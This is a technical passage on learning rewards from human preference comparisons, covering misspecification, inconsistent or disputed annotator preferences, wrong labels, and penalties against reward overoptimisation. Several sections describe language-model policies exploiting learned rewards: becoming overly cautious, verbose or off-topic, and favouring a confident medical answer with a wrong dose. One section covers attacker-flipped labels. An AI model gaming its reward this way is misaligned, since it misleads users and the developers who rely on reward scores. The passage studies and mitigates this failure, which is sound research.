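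Suppose instead that the reader's hidden state has only a few possible values, such as following the text or being lost. The learner can then use the probability of each value, given the history, as a feature. Those probabilities depend on how the reader's state changes in response to the text, which the learner doesn't know. Transition uncertainty therefore returns even in text generation, and the learner can't remove it by sampling more text, because only people's judgements carry information about the hidden state. Asking for judgements partway through a trajectory would help to show when the state changed, but would require more questions.

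Randomness in the hidden state also distorts the labels. Suppose one trajectory's reward exceeds another's by 4 when the reader is following and by 0 when the reader is lost, and each happens half the time. The average difference is 2. People prefer the first trajectory 98% of the time when the reader is following and 50% when the reader is lost, or 74% overall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 74% preference implies a difference of only about 1.05. As the learner collects more labels, its estimate converges to that number instead of 2.

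## What happens when the assumptions about the reward or the annotators are false?

In the example with the hidden state, more labels gave the learner a more precise estimate of the wrong number. This can also happen without a hidden state. A confidence set depends on a model of how labels arise from features, and if that model is wrong, the set can shrink around a parameter that misranks the responses.

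### How a wrong model shifts the estimate

Let $\theta^*$ now be the parameter of the linear reward closest to the true one. Let $p_i$ be the actual chance, given everything that happened before, that the annotator prefers the first response of the $i$-th pair. The model's error on that pair is

$$e_i=p_i-\sigma(\langle\theta^*,u_i\rangle).$$

The derivation of the ellipsoid assumed that each label minus its predicted mean averages zero. This step now fails, because the gradient at $\theta^*$ contains an extra term $\sum_i e_iu_i$. The matrix that bounded the noise has eigenvalues of at most 1, and the same fact bounds the new term:

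$$\Big\|\sum_i e_iu_i\Big\|_{V^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

The rest of the derivation still holds if we add $\tfrac2\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}$ to the radius $\beta$. If the typical size of the errors $e_i$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, this added term grows like $\sqrt n$. Widths shrink at best like $1/\sqrt n$, so the product of the two settles at a constant that more data can't reduce.

### Rewards that are not quite linear

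Suppose the only feature is length, and three answers (short, medium and long) have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.6, because the long answer rambles. Annotators compare the short answer with the medium one 10,000 times and never see the long one. The estimated weight on length is then about 1, so the long answer's estimated reward is about 2 higher than the short one's.

The width for the long answer is only 0.02. With $\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius for adaptive comparisons is about 39, so the lowest lead in the confidence set is 1.22 for the long answer and 0.61 for the medium one. A pessimistic learner therefore picks the long answer and loses 0.4. The long answer's true lead of 0.6 lies far outside its interval. Missing coverage would normally produce a large width, but here the width is small because linearity makes comparisons of short answers count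 as evidence about long ones.

The closest linear reward in this example is wrong by up to $\varepsilon=0.35$. In general, if a linear reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every response, reward differences are wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so $|e_i|\le\varepsilon/2$, and the radius must grow by $\varepsilon\sqrt n/\gamma$. In the example, this widens the interval to about 7 on each side, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

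A better fix is to add length squared as a second feature. The long answer then has a component that no comparison measured, and its width rises from 0.02 to 1.41. The drawback of richer features is a larger $d$.

With an optimal design, all widths are at most $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the error that remains forever is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/\gamma$. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied whether a learner can avoid the factor $\sqrt d$ when it observes rewards directly. They found that it can't, at least with a reasonable number of queries. For some feature maps with enough responses, finding one within $\delta$ of the best takes at least

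$$\frac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}8\Big(\frac\varepsilon\delta\Big)^2\right)$$

queries, even if the observations contain no noise. (Here $\delta$ is a loss, not a probability.)

The construction has one good response with reward $\delta$, and all the others have reward zero. The responses' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, and there can be exponentially many of them, as in the ReLU example. A linear reward whose weight vector points along the good response's features predicts $\delta$ for that response and between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for each of the others, so the problem satisfies the assumption. But every query to a wrong response returns zero, which gives almost no information about which response is good.

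The learner needs far fewer queries if it accepts a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues prove that about $4d\log\log d$ well-chosen queries are enough to get within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best response. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, about 35,000 queries are enough for a loss of up to $184\varepsilon$, while a loss of $2\varepsilon$ can take more than $10^{55}$.

The factor $\sqrt d$ doesn't appear in ordinary supervised learning. If test responses come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error of a least-squares fit is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out data and still be wrong by far more than $\varepsilon$ on the responses a learner selects. The error for a policy close to the reference policy falls between these two cases. By the argument behind the chi-squared penalty, its average error is at most $\sqrt{A(\pi)}$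 times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, where $A(\pi)$ is the average density ratio. For the 200-token example with an average ratio of 52, that factor is about 7, compared with 91 for $\sqrt{2d}$.

Online, Lattimore and colleagues use a learner that eliminates poor options in phases and spreads its queries over the remaining ones by a near-optimal design. With $k$ options, its regret over $n$ rounds is at most a constant times

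$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n.$$

The second term grows in proportion to $n$, because the learner may keep losing about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in every round. This algorithm is hard to adapt to options that change from round to round, as responses do when the prompt changes. The standard optimistic algorithm handles changing options, but Lattimore and colleagues show that it can fail if the reward isn't exactly linear. The radius of its confidence set grows like $\sqrt{d\log n}$, while the bias can grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. For comparisons with two features, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the worst-case bias overtakes the noise part of the radius after about 300,000 labels. A larger bonus fixes this only if the learner knows $\varepsilon$.

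### Misspecification with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the loss is quadratic in the reward error, which also helps when the error never goes away. If the estimate is wrong by at most $e$ for every response, the loss in penalised value is at most $\eta e^2/2$, while without a penalty the loss can be $2e$. With $d=100$ features, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=5$, the optimal-design bound gives $e\approx0.15$, so the loss is at most about 0.06 with the penalty and 0.30 without it. In general, the bound on the penalised loss is about $\eta d\varepsilon^2$.

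Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, claim a stronger result for online learning. Their learner observes noisy rewards, fits one of $N$ candidate reward functions by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus the constant $\varepsilon$, and samples from the Gibbs policy. They bound its regret over $T$ rounds by order

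$$\eta\Big(d\log\frac{NT}\delta+T\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is an eluder-type dimension and $\delta$ is again the failure probability. The term for misspecification has no factor $d$, so in the example it would be 0.0005 per round instead of 0.05.

However, the proof seems to omit a factor. In the appendix, the widths depend on a tolerance $\Lambda$, which must be at least of order $T\varepsilon^2$, but Lemma B.6 bounds the sum of their squares by a multiple of $d$ without any factor of $\Lambda$. For a single response whose reward could be anything from 0 to 1, the squared widths add up to about $\Lambda(1+\log(T/\Lambda))$, while $d$ is about $\log(1+T/\Lambda)$. Restoring the factor gives a term of order $\eta dT\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, which agrees with the calculation above.

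For problems with $H$ steps, their misspecification term is $\eta H^3T\varepsilon^2$, so it is a thousand times larger with ten steps than with one. Both results require the learner to know $\varepsilon$. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses for $\varepsilon$ and selecting among them. They leave preference feedback and heavy-tailed reward errors to future work. Heavy tails matter because a single $\varepsilon$ must cover every possible response, including very rare ones on which the reward model may be badly wrong.

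### Flaws that the features do not encode

Suppose two answers to a question about a medicine have identical features, but one gives the wrong dose. The true reward is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the other. Because the feature difference is zero, the estimated reward difference is zero, and its confidence interval has zero width even before anyone compares any answers.

More labels can't correct this. If annotators compare the two answers 100 times, the correct one wins about 69 times, but each comparison adds $\log2$ to the loss for every $\theta$, so the estimate doesn't change. An optimistic learner gains nothing by asking about the pair, and an optimal design gives it no weight. A larger radius doesn't widen the interval either, because the radius is multiplied by zero. The interval needs a separate constant term, which is why the bound of Lattimore and colleagues on the reward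 error, $\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$, includes the first $\varepsilon$. In this example, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4, half the difference in true reward.

If the two answers have exactly the same features, the Gibbs policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. The blind spot does more harm when the features also encode a small advantage for the flawed answer. Suppose the answer with the wrong dose sounds slightly more confident, and annotators have compared confident and hesitant answers so often that the learner estimates an advantage of 0.1 with almost no uncertainty. With $\eta=50$, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by $e^5\approx148$. If the reference policy gave it 1% of the time and the correct answer 99%, the trained policy gives it 60% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.89 to 0.42. The same happens with a pessimistic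 learner, because there is hardly any uncertainty to penalise.

Developers can detect such flaws by having people compare responses with nearly equal features. If the features captured everything that matters, each response would win about half the time. In the example, 69 wins out of 100 is almost four standard errors from an even split. Algorithms that choose pairs by width never select such pairs, so developers would have to reserve some labels for them.

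### Features trained along with the reward

Training the features could remove the blind spot, because the network could learn to represent the dose. But the ellipsoid's guarantee then no longer holds, because it assumes the feature differences are fixed before the labels are collected.

Suppose annotators compare 10,000 pairs of equally good responses, with no response in more than one pair, so every label is a coin toss. A flexible enough network can learn a feature that is 1 higher for the winner of every pair. If we then treat this feature as fixed, its width is 0.01, and with $\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the interval for its weight runs from 0.78 to 1.22, even though the true weight is zero.

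One fix is to train the features on one part of the comparison data, freeze them, and build the confidence set from the other part. The feature differences in the second part are then independent of its labels. The confidence set is valid if the true reward is linear in the frozen features, which is not guaranteed.

If developers want a guarantee for the whole network, they have to deal with a loss that may not be convex. Write $\Delta_i(\theta)$ for the reward difference in the $i$-th pair, which is no longer linear in $\theta$. The second derivative of the loss is

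$$\nabla^2\mathcal L=\sum_i\sigma'(\Delta_i)\,\nabla\Delta_i\nabla\Delta_i^\top-\sum_i\big(y_i-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\nabla^2\Delta_i.$$

The first sum is the familiar curvature, with gradients in place of features. The second is zero for a linear reward, but for a network it can cancel the curvature that the proof relies on. Zhu and colleagues bounded the second sum by its largest possible size, so their bound for trained features never falls to zero.

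Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that the label errors in the second sum average to zero at the true parameter. They prove that the error in the parameters then does shrink like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. In the linear case, their result improves on the earlier bound less than they suggest. They criticise that bound for a term proportional to $\lambda$ that doesn't vanish, but the term does vanish with the usual choice of letting $\lambda$ fall like $1/n$ in their averaged matrix.

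The nonlinear result needs several conditions that large networks don't satisfy. The smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of the average outer product of the gradients must be above zero. With fewer comparisons than parameters, $\alpha$ is always zero, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters would need at least 7 billion comparisons. In a standard transformer, $\alpha$ is zero for every dataset, because one can scale up the query weights and scale down the key weights without changing any output. The allowed range of parameters must also be small, roughly in proportion to $1/d$ if everything else stays fixed.

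Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 parameters and preferences computed from the simulator's own reward. After 100 initial comparisons, the learned reward predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase $\alpha$ raised it to 96%. They report no repeated runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that gradient features are useful for choosing questions when the reward network is small.

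### Reward classes that are too large

A likelihood-ratio confidence set stays valid for any class of reward functions that contains the true reward, if the set's radius accounts for the size of the class. But the regret bound for an optimistic learner also depends on the class's eluder dimension, which is exponential in the input dimension even for a single ReLU neuron.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, give an explicit bound. Take rewards of the form $\max(0,\langle\theta,x\rangle+b)$, where $x$ has $d$ entries and length at most 1, and $\theta$ and $b$ together have length at most $R$. The eluder dimension at tolerance $\epsilon$ is at least

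$$\Big(\frac R{4\epsilon}\Big)^{d/2},$$

compared with order $d\log(R/\epsilon)$ for linear rewards. With $d=20$, $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is almost ten million compared with a multiple of 60. If the only responses available are directions that each activate a different neuron, no algorithm can avoid a long search, because finding the one nonzero reward among $k$ takes $(k+1)/2$ queries on average. Any faster algorithm therefore has to query other directions.

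It is the flat part of the ReLU that makes the dimension so large, not nonlinearity as such. If the slope of the activation always lies between $\mu$ and $L$, the eluder dimension is at most of order

$$d\,\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}\log\frac{RL}\epsilon.$$

A neuron whose slope is 0.1 below the threshold and 1 above it therefore increases the eluder dimension by a factor of at most about 100. Li and colleagues leave open whether the factor $L^2/\mu^2$ is necessary. They also give a strongly nonlinear class with a small eluder dimension. Each function in the class is the product of some subset of $d$ inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. The eluder dimension is at most $d$, although expressing these functions as a monotone function of linear features takes at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features.

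The size of the class is a separate obstacle. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to $N=2^{112\text{ billion}}$ functions, so $\log N$ is about 78 billion, and a bound proportional to $(\log N)/n$ is useless when $n$ is a few million comparisons. The bound that Chen and colleagues present as free of any complexity term depends instead on the number of parameters, which is only about 11 times smaller than $\log N$ at 16 bits per parameter.

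### Preferences that go in a circle

The remaining assumptions concern the annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if most people prefer A to B and B to C, then most people also prefer A to C. This can fail even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups:

| Group | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
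| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards, a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 59%, a cycle that no single reward function can reproduce.

The learner's estimates now depend on which pairs it asks about. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the estimated rewards are equal. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits those labels perfectly and estimates A's reward to be 0.75 higher than C's. This implies that A beats C 68% of the time, but the true rate is 41%. The confidence interval shrinks around 0.75, and only a direct comparison of A with C would reveal the mistake.

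One way out is to give up on a reward and work with preferences directly. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, treat training as a game between two language models. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

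$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)]+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)].$$

The game is symmetric, so at equilibrium both players use the same policy $\pi^*$, with

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(a\succ\pi^*\mid x)\big).$$

This is a Gibbs policy in which a response's reward is its win rate against the policy itself. No opponent can score above 50% against it after allowing for the penalties. In the example with three groups and a uniform reference policy, it gives each response one third of the time.

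Confidence sets still work in this setting. For example, we can model the log-odds of preferring $a$ to $a'$ as $\phi(a)^\top M\phi(a')$, where $M$ is antisymmetric so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign. The log-odds are linear in the entries of $M$, so the same ellipsoid applies. But $M$ has $d(d-1)/2$ free entries, which is 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

Pessimism also needs broader coverage. Suppose the learner has a lower confidence bound on $J(\pi,\pi')$ for every pair of policies, and picks the policy whose worst lower bound over all opponents is highest. The usual three-step argument guarantees it at least

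$$\frac12-2\beta\max_{\pi'}w(\pi^*,\pi')$$

against any opponent, where $w(\pi^*,\pi')$ is the width for comparing those two policies. With a reward, the data only had to cover the best policy relative to one reference. Here they have to cover comparisons of the best policy with every opponent that could exploit it.

### Annotators who disagree

A general preference model describes what a random annotator would choose, but that may not be the right target. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 2 and the other 40% prefer B to A by 4. A then wins 53.6% of comparisons, and the estimated reward puts it ahead by 0.14, but averaging the two groups' rewards puts B ahead by 0.4. This disagreement can't be detected from the pooled labels, because with only two responses some Bradley-Terry reward always fits them exactly. The estimation theory of Chen and colleagues still applies, since it requires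 only that the average label follow the Bradley-Terry formula, regardless of who gives the labels.

Disagreement also affects how much we can infer about people in general from the labels. Suppose ten random annotators from this population each compare A with B 1,000 times. If we treat the 10,000 labels as independent, the standard error of A's win rate is 0.5 percentage points. But the win rate depends mostly on how many of the ten belong to each group, so its true standard error is about 13 points. A confidence set based on the number of labels measures uncertainty about these ten people's preferences and is too narrow for the population's.

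Estimating a separate parameter for each group avoids the averaging but requires more labels. (Liu and colleagues' rationality parameter doesn't do this, because their annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it.) Sharing data across groups can reduce the number of extra labels if the groups' parameters have a common structure. *Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits* (2020) proves that such sharing helps when a learner faces many bandit problems whose parameters depend on the same small set of unknown linear features.

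The learner then needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards. A cautious rule maximises the reward of the worst-off group, using the lowest value in each group's confidence set. However, comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the result depends on the baseline. If we measure both groups' rewards from A, any chance of giving B makes the group that prefers A worse off than the baseline, so the rule picks A. For the same reason, it picks B if we measure from B. More labels don't settle which baseline to use, because that depends on how we compare different people's gains and losses.

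### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, a response with a true lead of 2 wins 80% of comparisons instead of 88%, and its estimated lead converges to 1.4. If the error rate is known and the same for all pairs, the learner can include it in the likelihood. If it varies between pairs, the estimate can also rank responses in the wrong order.

A stronger guarantee covers any $C$ flipped labels, even if an attacker chooses them after seeing the rest. Each flip changes a label by 1, so the radius has to grow by at most

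$$\frac2\gamma\min\{\sqrt C,\ C\,w\},$$

where $w$ is the largest width among the flipped pairs. In the example with 400 comparisons of A and B and four of A and C, flipping four labels of the first kind changes the estimated lead of B by at most 0.10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For C, the limit for a single flip is 2.0, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

If a fixed share $\rho$ of all labels is wrong, some error remains however many labels people provide. With an optimal design, this error is at most $\tfrac2\gamma\min\{\rho d,\sqrt{\rho d}\}$. For $\rho=1\%$, this bound is 0.2 with two features and 10 with a hundred, so in high dimensions even a small share of wrong labels can make the worst-case guarantee uninformative. When the learner observes rewards directly, small errors in every observation have the same effect as misspecification. If each observation is off by at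 most $b$, Lattimore and colleagues bound the error in the estimated rewards by $\varepsilon+(\varepsilon+b)\sqrt{2d}$.

### Labels that depend on earlier ones

Even correct labels can depend on one another. An annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon, or judge an answer more harshly after reading a very good one. The adaptive confidence set allows the choice of pairs to depend on the past, but it requires each label's noise to average zero given everything before it. In the gambling argument, if a gambler can predict the next error from the last few, the bound of 1 on expected wealth no longer holds.

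Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, prove a version for dependence that fades with time. They assume that someone who knew all the noise up to $k$ rounds ago could predict the current noise to have a mean of at most $\varphi_k$ in size. They divide the rounds into $k$ interleaved sequences, so that rounds 1, $k+1$, $2k+1$ and so on form one sequence. Within a sequence the noise is almost unpredictable, and the gambling argument works with a small correction. Combining the $k$ sequences gives a squared radius of order

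$$k\Big(d\log T+\log\frac k\delta\Big)+T\varphi_kS.$$

The learner also has to ignore the last $k$ rounds when it chooses its next query, which makes its confidence widths larger. The potential lemma's bound on the sum of their squares becomes $2kd\log(1+T/(\lambda kd))$. If the dependence decays like $e^{-k/\tau}$, choosing $k$ of order $\tau\log T$ makes the correction negligible, and the regret grows by a factor of about $\tau\log T$.

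The constants are large. With two features, $T=10{,}000$, $\tau=10$, $\lambda=S=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the recommended $k$ is 86 and the radius is about 49, compared with 5.6 for independent noise. The learner needs about 75 times as many observations to get an interval of the same size.

These results are for directly observed rewards, and the learner must know how quickly the dependence fades. Abélès and colleagues also assume that the available options don't depend on past noise. This assumption fails in online RLHF, where a policy trained on earlier labels generates the candidate responses. Abélès and colleagues expect the proof to still hold if the options depend only on labels at least $k$ rounds old, which developers could arrange by collecting labels in batches and leaving a gap before using them. But a gap doesn't help if an annotator has a lasting bias,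 because $\varphi_k$ then never falls to zero, and the error stays in the estimate as it does with a misspecified reward.

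## Do uncertainty penalties stop language models from exploiting a learned reward?

The width that a pessimistic learner uses to penalise reward estimates is too small if developers train the features along with the reward, as they normally do for language models. Researchers therefore often use a substitute that behaves like the width, such as disagreement among several reward models, distance in the reward model's feature space, or the prediction error of a second network. Another approach trains the reward itself to be pessimistic.

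### Disagreement among reward models

Suppose we fit a linear reward many times, each time on a new resample of the comparisons. The fitted parameters scatter around $\hat\theta$ with a covariance of roughly $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the second derivative of the loss. The estimated reward difference for a feature difference $u$ then has a standard deviation of about $\|u\|_{H^{-1}}$ across fits. This is the width, except that $H$ weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function. In the example with 400 comparisons of A and B and four of A and C, the estimates of C's lead would vary about ten times as much as the estimates of B's. We can therefore train several reward models and penalise responses whose estimated rewards vary between them, without computing any matrix.

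*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) penalizes uncertainty by scoring each response with the lowest reward from an ensemble of reward models, or with the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) finds that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward but don't eliminate it.

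How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make different errors. Suppose a hundred responses are equally good and each model's reward errors have a standard deviation of 1. With one model, the highest estimate is about 2.5 too high. If we score each response by the lowest of five models' estimates and their errors are independent, the highest score is about 0.35 too high. But if the five models share four fifths of their error variance, the highest score is about 1.8 too high. Adding models doesn't correct the ranking errors they all share, because those errors cause no disagreement.

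Reward models that start from the same weights tend to make the same errors. For a linear reward, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences, so training never changes the weights in a direction that no comparison involved. Models with the same initial weights therefore agree exactly about that direction, even if they see the data in a different order, and yet the confidence set is widest there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves the same property for the trained layer of a simple two-layer network.

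Developers usually start every reward model in an ensemble from the same pretrained network and give each one a new last layer with random weights. The random weights cause some disagreement about unfamiliar responses, but the amount depends on how large the initial weights are, not on the data. The models also learn from the same comparisons, so if longer answers won more often, all of them can overrate the same long answers.

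A small ensemble also misses most directions in feature space. Five linear rewards with the same features differ from one another in at most four independent directions. With 4,096 features, all five agree along at least 4,092 independent directions, and a policy can move along these without any penalty.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared ensembles with single reward models on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each policy with PPO. For every method in the table, GPT-4 compared the policy's responses on four sets of prompts with those of the same opponent, a policy trained with their own reward model and penalty. The table shows the opponent's wins minus its losses in percentage points, averaged over the four sets, so a lower number is better for the method.

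| Reward used in training | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 53 | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| One model with a KL penalty | 37 | 43 | 27 | 40 |
| Ensemble, average | 40 | 29 | 28 | 35 |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 31 | 45 | 38 | 34 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 37 | 39 | 38 | 39 |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model without a penalty. But scoring by the ensemble's lowest reward clearly beat plain averaging only on Llama 2, and it did much worse on Mistral and Qwen. Subtracting the variance didn't reliably help either. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out individual errors, not from penalising disagreement. Across the four language models, one reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as the two ensembles that penalise disagreement, and it takes less compute to train.

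### Distance in feature space

The most direct way to get a width from a trained reward model is to freeze it and use its last hidden layer as $\phi$. With 4,096 features, the data matrix has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the model has parameters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed a penalty of this kind in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, and trained the policy against the least favourable reward in the resulting confidence region. This is the substitute closest to the original ellipsoid. However, the features were trained on the same labels, and a flaw that the last layer doesn't encode still has zero width.

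Miao and colleagues change the features as well. Their reward model compresses each response into a short vector $s$ with some random noise added, and the training loss charges for the information that $s$ keeps about the response. This is meant to remove details that don't help to predict preferences. They then compute the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors over responses from the reference policy, and subtract a multiple of

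$$D=\sqrt{(s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}$$

from the reward. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $s$ is from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction.

They call this penalty theoretically equivalent to pessimism. Suppose the reward is linear in $s$, and both responses in each of $n$ comparisons are independent draws from the reference policy. The difference between their vectors then has covariance $2\Sigma$, so the data matrix is about $2n\Sigma$ and the width is about $D/\sqrt{2n}$. The weight on $D$ must therefore be about $\beta/\sqrt{2n}$ to match the ellipsoid, which means it should shrink as people label more comparisons.

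These assumptions don't hold in their experiments. A small neural network computes the reward from $s$, so the reward isn't linear. The comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless responses, which Anthropic's models had written, while the reference policies were fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. $D$ therefore measures how unusual a response is for the reference policy, regardless of how many similar responses annotators compared.

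The derivation also treats the two responses in a pair as independent, although they answer the same prompt. Suppose one entry of $s$ has variance 1, and 0.9 of that comes from differences between prompts. The squared difference within a pair then averages 0.2 instead of the 2 that independence would give, so the true width in this direction is about 3.2 times as large as the formula gives.

The table compares the penalised policy with policies trained on the same reward model with either no penalty or a KL penalty. The numbers are the penalised policy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. The harmlessness prompts test whether the model avoids giving harmful answers.

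| Opponent and test prompts | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, helpfulness | 4 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| No penalty, harmlessness | 23 | 22 | 15 | 26 |
| KL penalty, helpfulness | 44 | 35 | 34 | 46 |
| KL penalty, harmlessness | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness, where the unpenalised policies got worse late in training. The KL penalty worked almost as well there, but did badly on helpfulness. This suggests it was too strong for the helpfulness prompts, since the policy with no penalty did much better on them. A weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap, but the comparisons don't vary its weight. Miao and colleagues also trained with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which lowers the risk of exploitation. The distance penalty's lead over no penalty then shrank to 2 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness.

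GPT-4 also labeled responses as exploiting the reward if they were excessively cautious, off-topic, or verbose and repetitive. These responses had much larger distances than the others on all four models. The pattern did not appear in the feature space of a standard reward model, so a distance penalty may not work as well with an ordinary last layer. GPT-4 also judged the quality of the responses, so an error it misses would not show up in either measure.

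The distance can also serve as a warning during training. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, then $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and only 1% of reference responses should exceed its 99th percentile. Miao and colleagues find that the share of the policy's responses above this threshold rises sharply as outliers appear, and they suggest using this share to decide when to stop training. But the share measures how much the responses have changed, so a better policy could also raise it.

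### Prediction error as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a "curious" agent trains a network to predict some fixed function of what it sees and seeks out situations where the predictions are poor. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the prediction error from the learned reward in best-of-$N$ sampling, an approach they call caution.

A second network learns to predict the output of the reward model's tenth layer. It trains on up to 5,000 examples that the language model generated by answering questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At test time, each response's score is its reward minus a multiple of the squared prediction error.

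For linear networks, the prediction error is related to the width. Suppose the features of all the training examples lie in some subspace. Training makes the predictor match the target there, but leaves its initial random weights unchanged in every other direction. The prediction error is then roughly proportional to the squared length of the component of a response's features outside the subspace. The width also becomes very large outside the subspace as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

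Inside the subspace, however, a fully trained linear predictor has no error, so its error is the same whether there were four comparisons or 400. The predictor also isn't trained on the comparisons used to train the reward. If the language model often produces a kind of response that annotators never judged, the penalty will be small even though the reward is a guess.

Yu and colleagues prove a theorem for this linear setting. The candidates' features are normally distributed, and the learned reward equals the true reward plus a spurious linear term that depends only on features outside the subspace. If the spurious term varies $\rho$ times as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-$N$ gets a fraction

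$$\frac1{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the best possible true reward on average. With the penalty, the loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $N$. The best possible reward grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the fraction lost goes to zero.

But the theorem doesn't explain overoptimisation, because with Gaussian errors the true reward keeps rising with $N$ even without the penalty.

The number of candidates at which the penalty starts to help can also be very large. Suppose $\rho=1$, every feature and the true reward have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is the exact distance from the subspace, with the smallest weight the theorem allows. With 512 candidates, the best one has a true reward of about 3.0, and ordinary best-of-$N$ gets about 2.2. The penalty raises this to about 2.9 if there is only one direction outside the subspace, but lowers it to about 1.9 if there are a hundred.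 In the second case, the distance depends mostly on the 99 directions that don't affect the learned reward, so the penalty adds more noise than it removes.

Yu and colleagues ran their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They judged each selected response by whether its final answer was correct, so the measure of true quality doesn't depend on another language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at the largest, 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains a range of difficult reasoning tasks.

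| Selected by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

At $N=512$, the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and part of it on the other two tests. But developers can choose a smaller $N$, which has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty because best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence from the original policy of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Comparing each method at its best $N$ is therefore a fairer test. The combined score still leads by 3.3 points on GSM8K, but by only about 1 point on the other tests, where the 95% intervals overlap.

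On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best method ignored the reward altogether and picked the response with the smallest prediction error. This isn't pessimism about a reward estimate, because the estimate no longer plays any part. Even in the combined score, the penalty has about four times the weight of the reward. (The published formula subtracts $0.8$ times the penalty from the full reward. But in the experiments that vary this weight, a value of 1 removes the reward entirely, so the actual score must be a weighted average.)

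Part of the improvement probably comes from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most responses contain the right answer, but some don't present it in the required format, and the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, but the combined score ranked it 996th. They compare their method with several other ways of sampling, but not with a majority vote over final answers, which also favours typical responses and needs no reward model.

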